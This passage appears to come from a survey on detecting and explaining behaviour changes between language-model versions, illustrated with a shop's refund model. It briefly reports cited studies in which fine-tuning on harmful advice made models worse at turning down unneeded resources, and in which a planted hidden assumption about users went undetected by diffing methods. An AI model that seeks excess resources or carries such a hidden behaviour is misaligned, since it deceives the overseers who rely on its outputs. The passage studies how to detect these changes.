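But this test also measures only an average. With 10,000 requests, the new version's referral rate is 0.7 percentage points lower (90% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.97). The new version therefore passes at a margin of one percentage point, although McNemar's test detected a difference from the old one. Both results are correct, but neither shows that 70 of the 100 legal threats now get a different decision. The shop needs a separate margin for each region it cares about.

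### How small a change a test can detect

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) treats a drift test as an instrument that has to be checked before its readings can be trusted. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured whether they then behaved worse on unrelated questions. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model turns down resources or powers that its task doesn't require.

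The first check compared each model with itself. Across 40 set-ups, two samples from the same model typically differed by about three percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 comparisons, which is what chance alone would produce. Few earlier studies had made this check. Kaplan mentions one exception, a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from 2023, in which the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

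Kaplan then calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With the 30 questions, this change was between about 3 and 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. For a set of 35 harmful requests with one wording each, it was between 11 and 23 points. Halving these figures takes four times as many questions. Adding wordings helps less than adding questions, because a model tends to respond similarly to all the wordings of a question.

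For the shop, whose noise floor is 2%, the smallest detectable change in the referral rate is about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{0.02}{n}}$$

or 0.4 points with 10,000 requests and 1.3 points with 1,000. The true change of 0.7 points lies between the two. If the shop finds no change in 1,000 requests, it should report how large a change it could have missed.

An overall score was as misleading in Kaplan's tests as it is for the shop. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the average fell by only 2.6 points after harmful training, which was within the noise, but the score for turning down extra resources fell by about 18 points.

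The model's settings can also hide a change. One model was trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful. When it reasoned in writing before answering, it scored only 1.2 points lower than a version trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it scored 30 points lower. Kaplan isn't sure why, but a shop that switches off reasoning to save money can't rely on a replay run with reasoning on.

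Kaplan also found that the same model's scores differed by up to three points between servers. This is another reason to run the old and new versions side by side when both are available.

### Cheap alarms for any change

Replaying 10,000 requests every hour would be wasteful. Two methods from a research group in France instead check a rented model for any change, which costs a few cents to a few dollars a year. Both examine the first token (a word or part of a word) of the model's answer to a very short prompt.

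Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two tokens. If the model's internal scores for these tokens differ by $g$, it picks the higher-scoring one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose an update moves $g$ from zero to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and an answer that used to vary becomes constant.

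To find these prompts, the researchers send many short ones three times each at temperature 0 and keep those whose answers differ. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and later check three new answers to each. Using several prompts guards against false alarms. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three responses all match by chance one time in four, but this happens on all five prompts only about one time in a thousand.

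In laboratory tests, the method usually detected even a single step of further training. The researchers then monitored 53 rented models for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The supplier's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for a Mistral model were going to a different, larger model. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per model per year. The method doesn't work everywhere, since the researchers found suitable prompts for only 78% of the 131 services they searched.

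An earlier method from the same group is cheaper still but needs a supplier that reveals the probabilities behind each token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest first tokens. These vary slightly from call to call, so the researchers average them over many calls and compute

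$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in two periods, and $k$ is the number of tokens. To see whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce, they shuffle the answers between the periods many times and recompute it. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes among 189 services. Two suppliers replied to their questions about earlier suspected changes, and both declined to give details.

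Neither method can show the shop whether any refund decisions changed, or which ones. The log-probability method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. An alarm is a reason to run the replay, though most alarms may be harmless. The absence of an alarm is only partly reassuring, because a supplier could route a one-letter prompt and a long complaint to different models.

The shop could also check for changes every day using requests on which the old version's five runs split three to two. These resemble the undecided prompts, and Dutta and colleagues found that close decisions are the most likely to change under a small disturbance. Running 50 of them a day would cost little. The old version may have referred most legal threats in all five runs, which would keep them out of this set, so the shop would need to add some.

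## Describing which decisions changed between versions

In the previous section's replay, the two versions decided 270 of the shop's requests differently. About 200 of these differences are noise and 70 are real changes, all on legal threats. Staff should probably read all 270, but a rule such as "requests with a legal threat" is easier to act on and to check on new requests. Researchers have used decision trees to find such rules in three ways: fitting a tree to each version and comparing the trees, fitting one tree to predict whether the versions agree, and growing one tree for both versions together.

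### Comparing two fitted trees

Comparing two trees works when the change is broad, such as a new 14-day limit. With smaller changes, it gives false alarms because, as Bastani and colleagues found, refitting alone changes many of a tree's splits. If one tree splits at 30 days and the other at 31, their predictions differ for every request made on day 31, even if the model's decisions on those requests haven't changed.

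The comparison can also miss real changes, as it does with the legal threats, because neither version's tree asks about them.

The shop can reduce the false alarms by fitting 20 trees to resamples of each version's decisions and counting a difference only if it separates nearly all the new trees from nearly all the old ones. In *What Changed?* (2021), Nair, Mattetti and colleagues instead tried to align the two surrogates. They fitted a set of rules to each model, using the first model to guide the second set, and matched the rules one to one. In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (2023), Haldar, Saha and colleagues objected that such a matching may not exist and that nobody had tested how well the rules predicted the differences.

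### One tree for "same" or "different"

DeltaXplainer ignores what the models decide and learns only whether they agree. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, describe four steps:

1. Pool the data used to train the two models.
2. Run both models on every case and label it "different" or "same".
3. Fit a decision tree to these labels. The only setting is the minimum number of cases in a leaf.
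4. Turn each path that ends in a "different" leaf into a rule, merging repeated questions about one column into a range.

The shop doesn't have the language model's training data, but its 10,000 saved requests will do. In the replay, 72 of the 100 legal threats flipped, compared with 198 of the other 9,900 requests, or 2%. The threat question has a gain of about 0.01, and every other question has a gain near zero because the noise falls evenly across requests. The tree will therefore ask about threats first if the minimum leaf size allows it:

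| Minimum leaf | Leaf that contains the threats | Flips | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 requests | 100 threats | 72 (72%) | Different |
| 200 requests | 100 threats and 100 other requests | 74 (37%) | Same |

The second row assumes that the column scores how threatening each message is, so that the tree can group the 200 highest scores. With a yes-or-no column, the tree could not separate the threats. Either way, the last step produces no rule, and staff would conclude that nothing in particular had changed. Decisions in the mixed leaf still flipped more than 18 times as often as the rest, so the flip rate is again more useful than the leaf's label. The direction of the flips should also be recorded, since 71 of the 72 went from referral to approval.

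Rida and colleagues tested the method on electricity prices, forest types and synthetic loan applications. For each test, they took 10,000 cases in order, altered the later ones, and trained one random forest on the earlier cases and another on all of them. They altered the data by adding slight noise, by shuffling values, or by shifting several columns by a fixed amount. The table gives the average number of rules for the electricity data and, in brackets, the share of differing cases that the rules caught:

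| Minimum leaf | Noise | Shuffled values | Fixed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case | 61.5 (39%) | 549.6 (51%) | 45.0 (84%) |
| 0.1% of cases | 31.9 (40%) | 302.6 (54%) | 34.2 (85%) |
| 1% | 2.0 (25%) | 30.3 (51%) | 7.5 (82%) |
| 2.5% | 0.5 (16%) | 12.1 (51%) | 3.4 (81%) |
| 10% | 0 | 2.6 (47%) | 0.9 (88%) |
| 25% | 0 | 1.2 (45%) | 0 |

The method works when the differences lie close together, as they do after a fixed shift. When they are small and scattered, it needs many rules and still misses most of the differences. In the noise test with no limit on leaf size, the models agreed on 61% of the cases that the rules flagged as differences.

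A rule can also be lost when the minimum leaf size is too large. In one loan test, a single rule with two conditions picked out 6.4% of the cases and predicted the differences perfectly. The rule still appeared with a minimum leaf size of 2.5%, but at 10%, nine of the ten runs produced no rule.

Rida and colleagues restricted DeltaXplainer to models with two possible answers and to numerical columns, and left tests with human readers for later. Language models also flip some decisions through noise, which no rule can describe. Even a perfect rule about legal threats would therefore catch only 72 of the shop's 270 flips, or 27%. As a check, the shop can fit the same kind of tree to two runs of the old version. Any rules in that tree come from noise.

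### One tree for both versions

A same-or-different tree doesn't show what either version decides, or how the changed region fits into the rest of the policy. The joint surrogate tree of Haldar and colleagues does. It begins with questions that apply to both models, choosing at each step the question $q$ that minimises

$$H_1(q) + H_2(q)$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ measure how mixed each model's decisions remain after the question. Once a single question could sort one model's decisions perfectly, or they are already all the same, the tree forks into a separate subtree for each model. The models differ wherever a leaf from one subtree overlaps a leaf from the other that has a different answer.

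For the shop, a tree like this might look as follows:

```
Was the purchase more than 30 days ago?
|-- yes: both REFER
|-- no:  Is the amount 200 dollars or less?
         |-- yes: Is there a legal threat?
         |        |-- yes: old REFERS, new APPROVES
         |        |-- no:  both APPROVE
         |-- no:  Is proof of purchase attached?
                  |-- yes: both APPROVE
                  |-- no:  both REFER
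```

This is easier to understand than a bare rule about threats, but it finds fewer of them. With a minimum leaf of 50, the 60 threats about small amounts get their own leaf, while the 40 about larger amounts stay mixed in with the approvals. The same-or-different tree finds all 100 because it splits on threats first. The shop would also have to relax the condition for a fork, because the old version refers 50 of those 60 threats and the new one perhaps 6, so neither is uniform there. It could show each version's more common answer at every leaf, as above.

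Haldar and colleagues compared 26 pairs of models on 13 data sets, using trees up to six questions deep. With a separate tree for each model, it took an average of 337 rules to describe the differences, because every overlap between two leaves with different answers makes a rule. With the joint tree, it took an average of 21 rules, which were about as precise but covered 23% fewer of the cases where the models differed.

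The comparison with a same-or-different tree is less clear. The joint tree's F1 score was 90% higher on average, but mostly because of one data set on which both methods did badly (0.19 against 0.03 for one pair of models, and 0.10 against 0.02 for the other). The median improvement in the published scores was only about 6%, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The same-or-different trees also needed fewer rules.

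The joint tree also failed to describe some differences. In one data set, two models disagreed on 11% of cases, but the tree's rules caught only 2% of those disagreements. Only 10% of the cases the rules flagged were real disagreements, which is no better than flagging cases at random.

The joint tree revealed an unwanted change in an advertising model. The model had overestimated how many people who don't own their homes would respond to an advertisement, and a correction was supposed to fix this. The tree showed that among those younger than 25 or older than 34, the corrected model predicted responses that the original had not.

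Both kinds of tree date from 2023, and neither seems to have been applied to a language model's decisions since. Haldar and colleagues called language an open problem because text doesn't come with readable columns. The shop can use its order fields and labelled concepts as columns, so a trial on its saved requests would take little work.

### Why a good imitation can explain a change badly

A tree that imitates a model well may still be a poor guide to why the model's decisions shift. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) found this in *SHAPSHIFT* for a model that stays the same while its inputs change, such as a bank's loan model whose approval rate rises because different people apply. They did not study model updates.

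One method fits a tree to the model and calculates how much of a shift in the model's predictions comes from more or fewer cases taking each branch. The unexplained remainder comes from leaves where the model's average prediction changed. For a neural network that predicts diabetes, an ordinary imitation tree with ten leaves left 73% of the shift unexplained, while a tree grown to explain the shift left 8.1%. The advantage was smaller on home loans, but ordinary trees also did substantially worse across 250 shifts in US census data.

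The purpose-grown tree chooses its splits to reduce

$$(P_l + Q_l)\,\left|\bar{h}_P(l) - \bar{h}_Q(l)\right|$$

in each leaf $l$. Here $P_l$ and $Q_l$ are the shares of earlier and later cases that reach the leaf, and $\bar{h}_P(l)$ and $\bar{h}_Q(l)$ are the model's average predictions for them. The tree therefore looks for groups that the model treats the same way in both periods.

The refund tree can get the direction of a change wrong. If legal threats double from 1% to 2% of requests, the model's referral rate rises by about half a percentage point. The tree's falls by 0.3 points, because it sends every threat to a leaf labelled "approve".

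Something similar is probably true of model updates, because the question that best predicts decisions may be unrelated to what changed. For example, the date question comes first in the shop's tree but has almost no gain when the shop predicts flips. Bewley and colleagues' method needs readable columns, so it can't work directly on text either.

### Describing the differences in words

Every tree so far depends on columns that someone has defined. A language model can instead read both versions' answers and describe the differences in words. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a program grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group as a statement of the form "Model A does X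 more".

To test each statement, another language model judged 500 new pairs of answers, deciding whether the behaviour was stronger in A, stronger in B or absent. The statement's frequency is the share of pairs where the judge found the behaviour. Its accuracy is the share of those pairs where the statement was right about which model showed the behaviour more strongly. Reporting the two separately matters for rare behaviour. One small model had learned to give risky financial advice, and the statement that it gave harmful advice had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%.

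The method also found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used more tables and headings and was less conversational. The method found the increase in tables without anyone creating a column for them beforehand, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. A second method, which analyzes the answers using the internal features of another model, found the same change but described it as an increase in pipe and hyphen characters.

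Both methods missed a behaviour planted in a model, which was trained to assume that its user was a woman. The assumption hardly ever showed in the model's answers to ordinary prompts. Kempf and colleagues point out that their tests measure only the differences a method finds, not how many it misses.

The shop would have the same problem with a random sample. A sample of 1,000 refund requests would include only about seven of the real changes, which may be too few to form a group. The shop would do better to show the language model the 270 flipped requests next to a sample of unflipped ones, because threats make up more than a quarter of the flips but only 1% of all requests.

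Another way to test a description is to see whether it helps someone predict the second model's decisions. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) had language models describe the differences between pairs of small classifiers, such as decision trees that predict diabetes. A second language model then predicted one classifier's answers from the description and the other classifier's answers. For pairs of decision trees that differed on 20 to 25% of cases, the predictions were right up to 80% of the time, or 90% when the description also drew on the trees' structure.

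Copying the first classifier's answers would have scored 75 to 80%, so the 80% is a small improvement at best. Accuracy on the cases where the classifiers differ is more useful, because copying scores zero there. In one test with logistic regressions, the best descriptions gave 64% accuracy on those cases and 83% on the rest. The shop should also report the two figures separately, because copying the old version's decisions would be right about the new version 97.3% of the time.

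In *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning*, Malladi, Menon and colleagues (2025) extended verbal descriptions to text classifiers. They generated inputs that show where two models agree and differ, then had a language model describe the pattern. Their descriptions were 18 to 24% more faithful than the best alternative. However, they generated the inputs with gradients, which a company that rents a closed model can't compute.

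Written descriptions and trees work well together. The shop can use the language model's descriptions to propose new columns, such as "mentions a lawyer". It can then fit a same-or-different tree to half of the saved requests and measure the flip rates on the other half.

### Predicting which answers will get worse

A description of past flips helps with requests that resemble them. For other inputs, a warning sign that marks individual answers as likely to have got worse would be useful. Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for one in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They studied five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tried to predict which multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions the old version had answered correctly but the new one got wrong.

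The best sign depended on the task. On multiple-choice questions, it was the new model's confidence in its answer. On harder mathematics and on programming, also comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the new answer often helped, though not for every update. Combining several of these comparisons rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

The old model's confidence did not consistently explain the losses either. On one multiple-choice test, the losses were concentrated among questions the old model had been unsure about, but in programming this link was weak and sometimes reversed.

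The signs were also weaker without an answer key to identify the questions that the old version got right. On those questions in that multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 (0.5 is guessing). Across all questions, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.63, probably because the new model is also unsure about questions that the old one got wrong.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. This recovers some losses but also undoes some of the new version's improvements. Only one of the three cases they highlight gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three of the test's 164 programming problems. They had chosen the sign after seeing the results.

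A refund decision is closest to a multiple-choice answer, so confidence is the natural sign for the shop to try, perhaps measured by how evenly five runs split. But confidence may not help with legal threats, because the new version approves 90 of the 100 requests that contain them and may do so as consistently as it approves ordinary requests.

### Explaining the change itself

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a change in a language model needs its own explanation. Explaining only the new version can't show which of its behaviors are new, and comparing separate explanations of the two versions doesn't show that the update caused the difference. The same objection applies to comparing two trees, each fitted to one version. A same-or-different tree at least describes the change directly, although the paper cites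 neither DeltaXplainer nor the joint surrogate tree.

They set out ten requirements for such an explanation. These include measuring both versions in the same way, holding up when the prompts are reworded, and making claims that an experiment could refute. The explanation should also be specific to the update, which they check with a placebo. In their main example, training a small model on bad medical advice lowered its rate of recommending urgent care by more than ten percentage points. The placebo, a copy trained in the same way on correct advice, showed no significant change in that rate, but the 95% interval was wide, from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 18.

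The example also shows why finding what changed requires the original model. For one prompt, an analysis of the retrained model alone ranked "headache" as the most influential word, but a comparison with the original showed that "mild" had gained the most influence.

Much of this can't be done with a rented model. Ciaperoni and colleagues accept that an outsider can trace a change only to kinds of input, not to parts of the network, and that a true placebo needs another model variant from the supplier. Comparing two runs of the old version is only a partial substitute, because it doesn't show the changes that any update would have caused.

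Ciaperoni and colleagues also argue that nobody can anticipate the next change or fix this one precisely without knowing the mechanism, so detecting and measuring a change is not enough. Knowing the mechanism matters more to the developer than to the shop, which can send every legal threat to a person without knowing what happened inside the network.

The shop still needs to know whether the threat itself matters. It can delete only the threat from each of the 100 letters and run both versions again. If the old version now approves most of the letters, the threat caused the referrals, and the update removed that effect. If the old version still refers them, the cause was something that tends to accompany a threat, such as an angry tone. The shop should then look for other angry letters that the new version has started to approve.
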